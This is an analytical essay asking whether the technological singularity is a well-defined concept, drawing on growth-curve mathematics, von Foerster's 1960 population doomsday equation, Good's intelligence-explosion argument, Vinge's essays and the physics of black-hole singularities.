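# Is the technological singularity a well-defined concept?

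## Singularities in mathematics, and what a good definition requires

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point at which technology, usually artificial intelligence, advances so fast or so far that human affairs change beyond recognition. In 2026 the heads of several technology companies announced that it had begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collected their statements, including a letter in which the founders of the payments firm Stripe conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Researchers who replied disagreed about what the executives had claimed. Before asking whether the Singularity has begun, we therefore need to ask whether the term is defined well enough for anybody to be right or wrong about it.

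Superintelligence is intelligence far above the human level in practically every intellectual task. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in machine intelligence that recursive self-improvement might cause.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh expected machines to pass the human level within 30 or 40 years but thought runaway growth improbable. One of his reasons is that a machine could keep improving forever without passing a fixed limit. If its intelligence starts at 1 and grows by a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, it never reaches 2.

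### Growth curves

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function or equation stops giving a finite, well-behaved value, as 1/x does at x = 0. The capital letter in "Singularity" distinguishes the supposed technological event from the mathematical term. A growing quantity can reach a mathematical singularity, but only if it grows in a particular way.

Let A be the quantity and A′ its rate of change. Suppose first that A grows in proportion to its size, as a population does when births steadily outnumber deaths. In the simplest case A′ = A, and if A starts at 1, the solution is A = eᵗ, where e is about 2.718. This is exponential growth. Its doubling time is constant, here about 0.69 units of time, and A is finite at every date.

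Now let the rate depend on the square of A, so that A′ = A². Doubling A quadruples the speed at which it grows. From the same start, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t). The reciprocal, 1/A, starts at 1 and falls at a constant rate of one per unit of time, so it reaches zero at t = 1, where A has no finite value.

| t | A′ = A, so A = eᵗ | A′ = A², so A = 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
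| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.72 | no value |

In the right-hand column, A takes half a unit of time to go from 1 to 2, a quarter to go from 2 to 4 and an eighth to go from 4 to 8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into one unit of time. Blow-up is growth in which a quantity passes every finite level before a fixed date. The best-known kind is hyperbolic growth, which has the form 1/(t* − t), where t* is the date at which the curve becomes infinite.

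Both examples belong to one family, A′ = kAʳ, which the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), takes as the standard starting point for modelling self-improving AI. With r = 1 the growth is exponential. With any r above 1 it blows up. If k and the starting value are both 1, the date works out at 1/(r − 1), so r = 2 gives t = 1, r = 1.1 gives t = 10 and r = 1.01 gives t = 100. An exponent barely above 1 postpones the infinity without preventing it. (Outside this family there is also growth that overtakes every exponential and yet never blows up. "Super-exponential" covers that kind and the blow-ups together.)

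Walsh's first complaint about the name is that many people who expect a Singularity argue only for exponential growth, and a function such as 2ᵗ has no mathematical singularity. An exponential curve also has no turning point of its own. Because its doubling time is constant, any stretch of the curve looks like any other stretch drawn to a different scale. Walsh's working definition dates the Singularity from the building of a machine able to redesign itself, and uses the exponential only to describe what happens afterwards.

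Real exponential growth also ends. The standard model of this is the logistic curve, or S-curve, which adds a braking term to give A′ = A − A²/K, where K is the ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000 and a starting value of 1 again, the braking term at first reduces growth by only a thousandth. At t = 3 the pure exponential is at 20.1 and the logistic at 19.7, a gap of about 2 per cent. At t = 5 they are at 148 and 129. By t = 10 the exponential has passed 22,000, while the logistic is flattening out at 957. Someone whose measurements stopped at t = 3 and had an error of a few per cent could not tell which curve they were on, let alone where the ceiling was.

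The same caution applies to hyperbolas. Ord doubts that anyone who works with these models believes a real quantity will become infinite. Modellers believe that the equation has a range of validity, the conditions within which it gives correct answers, and that something else takes over before t*. It can still be a very good model. If A′ = A² held until A reached 1,000, it would have been right about a thousandfold rise and for 99.9 per cent of the time to t*. Beyond t = 1 the formula gives negative numbers, which are meaningless for a population or a stock of computers.

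So the objection that nothing real is infinite does not refute a forecast of blow-up, though it does oblige the forecaster to say where the equation stops working. Nor is a model that stops working, by itself, a sign of a mathematical singularity. As Elias points out in a post on the imprecision of the term "singularity", people discard models for many reasons, such as a rival that predicts better or explains more simply.

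### Four ways to be ill-defined

People who call the Singularity ill-defined could be making any of four complaints, and the remedies differ.

One fault a term can have is ambiguity, or having more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of "child", which can mean offspring of any age or only immature offspring. A speaker can resolve the ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend. "The Singularity" is plainly ambiguous. In July 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, none of the executives he was answering had defined the word. He therefore had to test their claim against several meanings: technology growing beyond human control, people merging with computers, a future nobody can foresee, and a machine far beyond any human.

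That October, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic took a position. In *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, Clark (2026) used the word to mean that AI drastically raises the pace of science and technology as a whole, until humans find it hard to keep up. That could happen without humans merging with machines, so a "yes" in Clark's sense doesn't answer the question for the other meanings. Having several meanings is the least serious of the four faults, because it is a fault of the word, and each separate meaning may still be well defined.

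Vagueness is harder to get rid of. A term is vague if it has borderline cases, and "child" in the sense of a young person has plenty, since no particular day ends a childhood. A speaker can't remove this vagueness by saying which meaning they intend. Declaring that a child is anyone under eighteen replaces the concept with a new and sharper one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises judging such replacements by their simplicity, how much ordinary usage they conserve, and how fruitful they are. Clark's definition is vague in the same way, because it doesn't specify how fast science has to move before people "find it hard to keep up", or which people.

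A definition can also be incoherent, meaning it contradicts itself. "The exponential curve that reaches infinity in 2045" would be incoherent, because no exponential reaches infinity at any date. Evidence can't resolve the contradiction, so fixing the definition means dropping part of it.

The logician Gottlob Frege thought that vague terms were incoherent as well, and an old puzzle seems to support him. A one-day-old is a child, and one more day never turns a child into a non-child, so a person 36,500 days old is a child. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "vague" itself seems to have borderline cases, so on Frege's view the word "vague" would be incoherent too. His view would also make most of ordinary language incoherent.

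The Industrial Revolution better shows how much harm vagueness does. Nobody can name the day it began, and textbooks have usually put the start in the later 18th century. The University of Cambridge's *‘Nation of makers’* describes a database of more than 160 million records from censuses, parish registers and probate files, which historians now use to argue that Britain industrialised over a century earlier. City AM's *Industrial Revolution* reports that the share of male workers producing goods rose from 28 to 42 per cent between 1600 and 1700. The Open University describes an older dispute between two schools of historians that seemed to make no progress, and suggests new statistics as one way to resolve it.

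Historians disagree about the date of the Industrial Revolution partly because the term may refer to the spread of manufacturing work or to the arrival of steam-driven factories. Even once a historian has chosen a meaning, evidence from old parish registers can move the date by a century. But Britain in 1500 was clearly before the change and Britain in 1900 clearly after it, and research can narrow the dispute about the years between. That seems enough to make the term meaningful. So it would be unfair to reject the Singularity merely because nobody can give its exact date, but it is fair to ask for clear cases before and after it, and for what would count as evidence that it had happened.

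The last fault is dependence on the measure chosen. Walsh's second complaint is that "exponential growth in intelligence" reflects the choice of scale as much as the machines, because the exponential becomes a straight line if we plot the logarithm of the same scores. Ord gives an example from chess. Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, are logarithms of a more basic quantity, and the ratio of that quantity between two players gives the odds of one beating the other. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade can therefore be correctly described as improving linearly in Elo or exponentially in odds.

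Blow-up is less sensitive to the choice of measure. If a quantity goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. Other changes of measure can remove the infinity, though, and Ord's example of reliability, which fits the numbers in the table above, shows how. Let A be the average number of tasks a machine attempts for each one it fails, and let it grow as 1/(1 − t). The machine gets 90 per cent of tasks right at t = 0.9 and 99 per cent at t = 0.99. The share it gets right is 1 − 1/A, which equals t, so it rises in a straight line and reaches 100 per cent at t = 1. The infinity in A therefore corresponds to a machine that has stopped making mistakes at one kind of task.

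Ord borrows the physicists' term "coordinate singularity" for an infinity of this sort, which exists only because of how something is measured. The research organisation METR uses a measure similar to the one in the example. It tracks AI progress by a "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete. Ord argues that even an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, not infinite intelligence or even intelligence equal to a person's in every area.

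### What a testable definition has to state

The physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to devise new measures before he could know what he had reached. In 1927 he concluded that a concept means nothing more than the operations people use to measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) reports that philosophers now mostly regard this view as extreme and outmoded.

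Bridgman's more modest warning, that concepts do not automatically apply outside the domain in which they were first defined, holds up better. A numerical scale hides this problem because there is always a larger number, whether or not there is anything left to measure. A test marked out of 100, for example, cannot show how capable a machine is if it finds every question easy. "A thousand times more intelligent than a human" sounds like a measurement, but so far there is no way to measure it.

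An operational definition in the useful sense tells people which observation would show that the thing has happened and which would show that it has not. It need not exhaust the meaning of the term. For the Singularity it would have to contain:

1. a named quantity or event, so that the parties are arguing about the same thing;
2. a measure, meaning the rule that assigns a number to the quantity, or some other way of recognising the event;
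3. a condition or threshold that separates "it has happened" from "it has not";
4. a range of validity, within which the measure and any equation built on it give correct answers;
5. an observation that would count against the claim.

The Cambridge research on industrialisation nearly meets this standard. The quantity is the share of the workforce making goods, and the measure is a count of occupations in surviving records, which run from Elizabethan times to the eve of the First World War. If the share had stayed flat through the 17th century, that would have refuted the early date. Only the threshold is open to choice. A historian who set it at 40 per cent of male workers would date industrialisation to before 1700, and a colleague could reject that threshold while accepting all the data.

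Recursive self-improvement looks like the easiest candidate for the same treatment. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, calls it a threshold that people can in principle check, since a system is either doing it or not. But Ord uses the term for everything from humans doing almost all of the research to AI doing all of it, which makes it a matter of degree. Anyone who announces the Singularity on these grounds has to say what share of the research AI must be doing, how they measured that share, and what figure would have kept them from announcing it.

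## 1958 to 1965: von Neumann's remark, the population equation and Good's intelligence explosion

The word "singularity" and the idea of a machine that designs better machines appeared in print separately. In 1958 Stanislaw Ulam reported John von Neumann's remark about a coming singularity in human history. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in Illinois calculated the day on which the world's population would become infinite. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would design more intelligent ones. Writers now cite von Neumann's remark and Good's argument as origins of the Singularity, and the population equation is the classic example of a forecast that ends in infinity.

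### Ulam's sentence

After the mathematician and computing pioneer John von Neumann died in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote an obituary for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about how technology and human life were changing ever faster. Ulam wrote that this acceleration gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

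The obituary has nothing more on the subject. Ulam gave no date for the conversation and did not say who proposed the comparison. He put von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the preceding sentence, about the worry that people may lose interest in science, but used none in the sentence about the singularity. The claim that von Neumann predicted a singularity is therefore stronger than the evidence supports, and the wording may be Ulam's own.

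The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that Ulam sent a draft on 30 December 1957 to Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Institute for Advanced Study, where von Neumann had been a professor. Ulam explained that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline. The draft already contained the singularity sentence. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word. Ulam did change a few, such as replacing "divination of new truths" with "intuition of new truths", but he left the singularity sentence as it was. So no editor invented the sentence, but it is still only Ulam's recollection of a conversation with von Neumann, who had died and could not correct it.

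Von Neumann and Ulam both knew "essential singularity" as a technical term, but "essential" is also an ordinary English word, and Ulam gave no hint that he meant the technical sense. Mathematicians call the singularity of 1/x at x = 0 a pole. Near an essential singularity, by contrast, a function has no limit, not even infinity. The standard example is e raised to the power 1/x, which grows without bound as x approaches zero from the right and shrinks to zero as x approaches from the left. Taken literally, the phrase would describe a point near which almost anything could happen in history, rather than a curve going to infinity.

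The sentence mentions two things that speed up, technology and the way people live, but it gives no way of measuring either and doesn't mention intelligent machines. The phrase "as we know them" is the vaguest part. It has a weak reading and a strong one, and nothing in the text favours either. On the weak reading, the singularity has already happened, perhaps several times, because human affairs as a farmer of 1700 knew them did not continue. On the strong reading, human affairs of any recognisable kind would stop.

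Von Neumann's authority doesn't settle much either. Ulam thought most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were "amazingly correct", but added that von Neumann had been wrong to consider a new calamity extremely likely soon after the war.

### The population equation

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a prediction much more definite than Ulam's sentence. In "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot calculated that the human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

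Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot began with the usual assumption that crowding slows population growth, which produces the logistic curve. Fruit flies in milk bottles follow this curve quite well. They suggested that human populations might differ because people communicate. A larger population can form larger and more effective coalitions, which protect their members from hazards and improve their living conditions. Economists later developed related ideas into theories of long-run growth.

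Mathematically, this meant that growth per person rose with the number of people. They wrote N′ = aN, where N is the population, as for exponential growth, but made a proportional to N raised to the power 1/k. When k is 1, N′ is proportional to N², the equation used for the right-hand column of the earlier table.

The authors then collected 24 published estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and threw out figures that seemed merely copied from other figures. The best fit gave k = 0.99 and

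N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical error was about 7 per cent, which is small for a formula with three adjustable numbers and two thousand years to cover. The date came with an uncertainty of five and a half years either way, so the data could not have picked out a Friday. As Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out, 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

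The authors claimed that Napoleon could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300. They also ran it backwards and found a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They accepted that the formula fails there, because their theory assumes there are people who communicate. They expected technology to keep pace with population growth for at least three more generations. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

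The following March, *Science* printed letters from Robertson, Bond and colleagues in *Doomsday* (1961), together with a reply. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), critics called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and von Foerster and his co-authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusion. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern used von Foerster's papers to show that von Foerster alone wrote the replies. Von Foerster had prepared a withering answer to one letter when he learned, at the last moment, that its writer was joking. MacEachern could not establish whether the original article was a joke, a warning or both.

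Critics raised one serious objection, that the model neglected practical limits on how quickly a human population can increase (IBTimes UK, *Another Doomsday?*, 2026). Roughly a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age, so if each had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25 per cent a year. The equation requires that rate by the end of 2022, when it gives 46 billion people. A reader in 1960 could therefore have shown, without new data, that the equation would fail at least four years before its date.

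The table compares the equation with what happened.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth the equation requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1977 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 2.0% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% |

For more than thirty years there were more people than the equation predicted. In 1977 the demographer Keyfitz wrote in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* that the world was just passing four billion. Umpleby's bibliography in *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 *Science* article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Demographers repeatedly guessed too low in the 1960s and 1970s, and Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the hyperbola beat conventional projections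 in those decades.

Researchers disagree about when the population left the curve, largely because they compare different things. Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, dates the departure from 1960, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts it in the late 1970s and SciTechDaily around 1993. The actual growth rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent a year and then fell, while the rate the equation required kept rising and passed the actual rate in the 1970s. Because the population was already above the curve, its total did not fall below it until about 1994, some twenty years later.

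The authors also wrote that people would have to cut the birth rate to about half to hold the population steady. The rate is now slightly below half its 1960 level. The predicted doomsday, Friday 13 November 2026, passed without incident. A month earlier, the equation gave about two trillion people, while TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put the real number at about 8.3 billion.

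### A date that no trend can reach

A curve that goes to infinity on a given date passes every finite level before then. The number of people on Earth has some ceiling, so the population equation must stop being true by the time its curve reaches that ceiling.

The Earth's capacity makes little difference to when the equation must fail. If the Earth could hold 50 billion people, the equation would reach that limit about three and a half years before its date. With a limit of 100 billion, it would do so a little under two years before, and with a trillion, about two months before. Someone with no idea of the Earth's capacity can therefore still give a latest date for the failure. This isn't possible with an exponential formula alone. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, must also end at some point, but its formula gives a finite number for every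 year.

The argument proves that the predicted event, an infinite population, cannot happen. People tend to confuse this with a second conclusion, that the date marks the point where the model stops working and something else takes over. The second conclusion is true only in a weak sense, because the model may stop working long before that date. Growth fell below the required rate about fifty years before November 2026, and nothing demographic happened on the day itself. The date in a hyperbolic forecast is the last possible date for the trend, and reading it as the expected date of a great change is a mistake.

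The failure of the equation also leaves open what comes next. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's hyperbola by starting with a stronger feedback term, e raised to the power Ky, where y is the population and K measures how strongly numbers promote growth, and then replacing it with 1 + Ky. This approximation is accurate only while Ky is small, so it fails near the critical date, when Ky is large. But the original term is always larger than its replacement, so if it were restored, the population would still become infinite, and sooner. For the population to stay finite, something in the causes of growth has to change, and the equation doesn't specify what.

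Yakovenko proposes that the population peaks instead of becoming infinite. He plots 1/N, where N is the population. If growth is hyperbolic, 1/N falls to zero in a straight line. Using later data, he moves the date when the line reaches zero to 2030 and finds that the line fits only between about 1700 and 2000. Before that period growth was slower, and he attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. After 2000 the data turn away from zero. He therefore adds a term that keeps 1/N positive, and finds that the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then declines.

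This may be too neat. With his constants, the plain hyperbola gives 8.8 billion people for 2000, about 40 per cent too many, and a graph of 1/N makes that gap look small because all the recent values lie close to zero. The 8.3 billion reported for October 2026 is already above his maximum, although he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations' figures. According to Nautilus, the United Nations expects about 10 billion people by 2100. Replacing an infinity with a peak is reasonable, but a curve fitted to past data has again predicted the limit poorly.

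Past population data do not fix the critical date precisely. Yakovenko cites an earlier analysis by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 and found a reasonable exponent for each. *End of the world in 2026?* suggests that 2100 gives a fairly good fit with k = 1.17. A later date needs a steeper curve, and the historical estimates are too noisy to distinguish the combinations, so it is easy to defend the trend by moving the date. In 2010 *Hominid evolution* put the divergence at about 2040 and found no clear departure from the trend yet. Its formula gives about 17 billion people for 2026, twice the true number.

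Birchenall thinks the mathematics was sound and that von Foerster's mistake was to treat the conditions of one period as permanent. He imagines an observer in 200 BCE who projects forward the growth that followed the invention of farming and expects today's population by the year 1000. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* reports a compatible judgement from the demographer Dalkhat Ediev, who finds the fit exceptionally good from 1600 to about the middle of the 20th century. This suggests that von Foerster could have defended a narrower claim, that the population growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population over those centuries.

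Although the population equation proved false, it was more meaningful as a forecast than Ulam's vague prediction, which no census could have refuted. It gave a figure for world population in every year, so by 2000 anyone could see that it was wrong. The main requirement for a testable definition that it lacked was a limit on how far into the future it applied.

However, von Foerster and his co-authors had said only what would happen if growth continued as before, and they titled their 1962 reply "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection works out what follows from an assumption. Read that way, the doomsday equation is a piece of algebra and no event in 2026 could refute it, but it also gave nobody a reason to expect anything that year. Von Foerster's defenders therefore can't treat it as a claim about the future and also say that evidence can't refute it.

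### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a statistician in Alan Turing's codebreaking team during the Second World War, published his argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). According to a note by Good, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, the paper grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963. Most of the paper's section headings concern meaning, memory and assemblies of brain cells, because Good believed that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the brain or of thought. The argument that made the paper famous takes up a few lines and does not depend on any of that theory.

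A machine is ultraintelligent, by his definition, if it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The reasoning then runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

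Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

The third step nearly follows from the first two, but it depends on what "better" is compared with. The ultraintelligent machine could certainly design better machines than people can. That it could design a machine better than itself takes a further argument. One such argument is that people designed the ultraintelligent machine, so a superior designer should be able to improve on their work. This is plausible, but Good defines the machine as better than any one person, however clever, and machines are usually designed by large teams. A machine could be a better designer than every individual engineer and still be worse than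 the thousands who built it working together.

The larger gap is between the third step and the fourth. For one improvement to become an explosion, the loop has to repeat, and each round has to bring enough gain. Good didn't state this premise, but wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The following three loops all satisfy steps 1 to 3 if the starting machine, which has a score of 1, is already ultraintelligent.

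| Gain in each round | Time each round takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a half, then a quarter, then an eighth | constant | never reaches 2 |
| 10% of the current score | constant | exponential growth, 117 times the start after 50 rounds |
| 10% of the current score | shrinks in proportion as the score rises | blow-up after 11 times the length of the first round |

The first row is Walsh's series. In the third, the generation time (the time one round of the loop takes) falls as the machines improve, which produces the blow-up. Good doesn't say which row he had in mind or give a measure on which to record the scores.

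Good doesn't need the third row, because an intelligence explosion in his sense requires only that machines end up far ahead of people, and that lead can be finite. The argument against an infinite population therefore doesn't refute him. A critic would have to show that intelligence has a ceiling and that the ceiling is low. If machines could reach a thousand times the starting score before progress stopped, the second row would be enough for Good, and the curve would look like an ordinary S-curve over a long enough period.

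History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits Good with the idea that later took that name. His key passage describes a mechanism that could operate slowly or fast and could stop at any level of intelligence, rather than a break in human affairs or an infinity with a date. He did date the first stage, considering it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his judgement of the timing, though he had not claimed it was certain. Evidence against the fourth step would require an ultraintelligent machine whose successors turned out hardly better than itself.

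## 1983 to 1998: Vinge's limit on prediction and the comparison with black holes

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, combined Ulam's idea of a singularity with Good's idea of intelligent machines. He published a short opinion piece on this in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* reproduces the central passage, in which Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

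Vinge described a limit on prediction, whereas von Foerster's doomsday was a date on a curve and Good's explosion was a process. Vinge's idea was that beyond some point people cannot foresee events, because minds greater than theirs shape them. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, he gave this as his reason for the name "singularity", saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

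### The 1993 essay and its dates

Vinge (1993) set out the idea at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA sponsored in March of that year. He called the Singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Its cause would be greater-than-human intelligence, which he thought could come from computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain. He quoted Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann had in mind ordinary progress, not the superhuman intelligence that Vinge considered the essence of the Singularity.

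Vinge gave two time frames that don't quite agree. In the abstract, he wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by March 2023, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In the main text, he acknowledged that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. To avoid another prediction with no fixed date, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

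The year 2005 passed without a superhuman machine, as Vinge expected. March 2023 has also passed, and the human era did not end shortly afterwards. A defender could reply that Vinge predicted only that the means would exist by then, and that people may have had them without knowing it. His last date, 2030, is still to come, and judging that prediction will require a measure of intelligence that he did not supply. AI systems now solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. But Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, asks whether a program that plays chess far better than its engineers is therefore more intelligent than they are.

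Vinge did say what he would expect to see if he were wrong. If brains were far more powerful than most researchers believed, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. There would be some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". A testable definition needs this kind of contrary observation, but this one bears on whether superhuman machines will arrive, not on whether people could predict what happens once they do.

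Vinge's limit on prediction depends on his distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, while a "strongly superhuman" mind differs in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years without reaching one human insight. If machines only made everything happen ten times faster, a forecaster who used to see ten years ahead could still see one year ahead. That would be inconvenient, but prediction would still be possible. The limit therefore requires strong superhumanity, and Vinge conceded that it was hard to say precisely what that would be like.

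### Singularities and horizons in physics

In general relativity, Einstein's theory of 1915, gravity is the curvature of spacetime, which is space and time combined. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published the solution for the spacetime around a spherical mass. His formula contains the factor 1 − s/r, where r gives the distance from the centre and s, the Schwarzschild radius, depends only on the mass. For the mass of the Sun, s is about 3 kilometres. The formula also contains the reciprocal of this factor, which becomes infinite at r = s, where the factor is zero. The factor itself becomes infinite at r = 0, where s is divided by zero.

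A star that collapses inside its Schwarzschild radius, s, becomes a black hole. The surface at r = s is the event horizon, and nothing that falls through it, including light, can get out. The singularity is at r = 0. Landsman (2021), in *Singularities, black holes, and cosmic censorship*, treats these as two separate features and notes that both confused even Einstein and the mathematician David Hilbert.

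The infinity at the horizon turned out to resemble the trouble with longitude at the North Pole. Every line of longitude runs through the Pole, so the Pole has infinitely many longitudes, but the ice there is no different from the ice a metre away. Schwarzschild's coordinates have the same fault, according to Norton (2024), in *Einstein Against Singularities*: they assign many values to a single event. Other coordinates remove the infinity. (The infinite "time horizon" for AI systems, which depends on how testers score reliability, is an artefact of the same sort.)

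A standard measure of curvature that has the same value in all coordinates confirms this. Around a black hole, it equals 12s²/r⁶. At the horizon, where r = s, it equals 12/s⁴, which is finite and smaller for bigger black holes. It increases 64-fold each time r halves and grows without limit towards the centre.

Physicists took about forty years to sort this out. In the 1920s the astronomer Arthur Eddington used coordinates that removed the infinity at the horizon, but according to *Necessitating Spacetime* (2023) he did not at first seem to notice. Georges Lemaître showed in 1933 that the infinity was fictitious. Norton argues that Einstein must have known this in 1935, when he still treated the horizon as a real singularity. Einstein put the formulas before any geometrical picture of what they described, and no change of coordinates he considered legitimate could remove the infinity. The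 confusion lasted until the 1950s, when several physicists worked out the complete geometry (*Bridging time across null horizons*, 2025).

The infinity at the centre remains under every change of coordinates. Physicists do not define it as a point of infinite density, though popular accounts describe it that way. Schwarzschild's spacetime is empty, so it contains no matter whose density could be infinite. Nobody could take a reading at the singularity either, because spacetime breaks down there. Senovilla concludes in *A critical appraisal of the singularity theorems* (2021) that singularities are therefore not in spacetime.

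Roger Penrose avoided this difficulty in 1965 by considering the paths that light can follow, which do lie in spacetime, and asking whether they can continue. A path that ends suddenly indicates a singularity. Stephen Hawking, in *The Nature of Space and Time*, adds the condition that the spacetime cannot be embedded in a larger one. Without that condition, anyone could create a spurious singularity by deleting a point from a nonsingular spacetime, because paths would stop at the hole.

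Infinite curvature does not work as a definition either. *Spacetime Singularities* (2013) points out that curvature can grow without bound along a path that never ends, so nobody following the path would reach the infinity. Paths can also end where the curvature is finite. The lecture notes *Black Holes* give a two-dimensional example in which the curvature is zero everywhere. A paper cone is similar. Its surface is flat in the mathematical sense, because the paper unrolls without stretching, but an ant that walks straight to the tip cannot continue in a straight line.

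The definition by paths became standard, but in 1999 the philosopher Erik Curiel was still defending it, in *The Analysis of Singular Spacetimes*, against what he described as much controversy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) also warns of numerous difficulties in making the idea precise. The theorems show that paths end, but Senovilla and Garfinkle stress in *The 1965 Penrose singularity theorem* (2014) that the theorems do not establish whether the curvature becomes infinite.

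Physicists used the word "singularity" for half a century before they had a standard definition, so continuing disagreement about what Vinge's concept means seems a weak reason to dismiss it. But the physicists had exact equations throughout and could settle particular disputes by calculating.

Vinge's comparison conflates the horizon of a black hole with the singularity. He named the centre of the black hole, but "impenetrable" better describes the horizon, which hides the inside from people outside. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, uses the horizon to explain the idea that people cannot foresee what follows superintelligence, just as they cannot see into a black hole. This comparison does not work very well, because general relativity applies on both sides of a horizon. Physicists can therefore calculate what happens to someone who falls in, although people outside will never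 observe it. The future after superintelligence is supposed to be impossible to predict, but people who live long enough will observe it.

A black hole's horizon is also a point of no return, and Klainerman reads recent talk of an "event horizon" in AI in that sense, as the moment when machines can improve themselves without people. This is another separate claim, because a point of no return need not limit prediction. Someone going over a waterfall can't turn back, but an onlooker can predict the next few seconds very well.

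The comparison with the centre of a black hole is more useful, because general relativity fails there. The Long Now Foundation quotes Hawking's remark that the laws of science and our ability to predict would break down at the singularity, which is much closer to Vinge's phrase about discarding models.

### Where a theory stops

A theory can be very accurate within its range of validity and badly wrong outside it. Newton's formula for kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is the object's mass and v its speed. For a spacecraft leaving the Earth at 11 kilometres per second, it agrees with Einstein's formula to about one part in a billion. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, c, Newton's formula gives 0.405mc² and Einstein's gives 1.294mc², more than three times as much.

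Nothing in Newton's formula for kinetic energy indicates this. At the speed of light, it gives ½mc², which is finite. Physicists learned where the formula fails by measuring fast particles.

Other theories do contain signs of where they fail. Late nineteenth-century physics implied that a hot oven contains an infinite amount of radiant energy, but real ovens contain a finite amount. The theory was accurate for long wavelengths and failed for short ones, where quantum theory replaced it. *Spacetime Singularities* says that a singularity in a physical theory typically means that the theory breaks down there and that physicists need a broader one. *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) applies this to black holes, arguing that their singularities are artefacts of an incomplete theory rather than physical things. It describes this view as widely held among philosophers of science.

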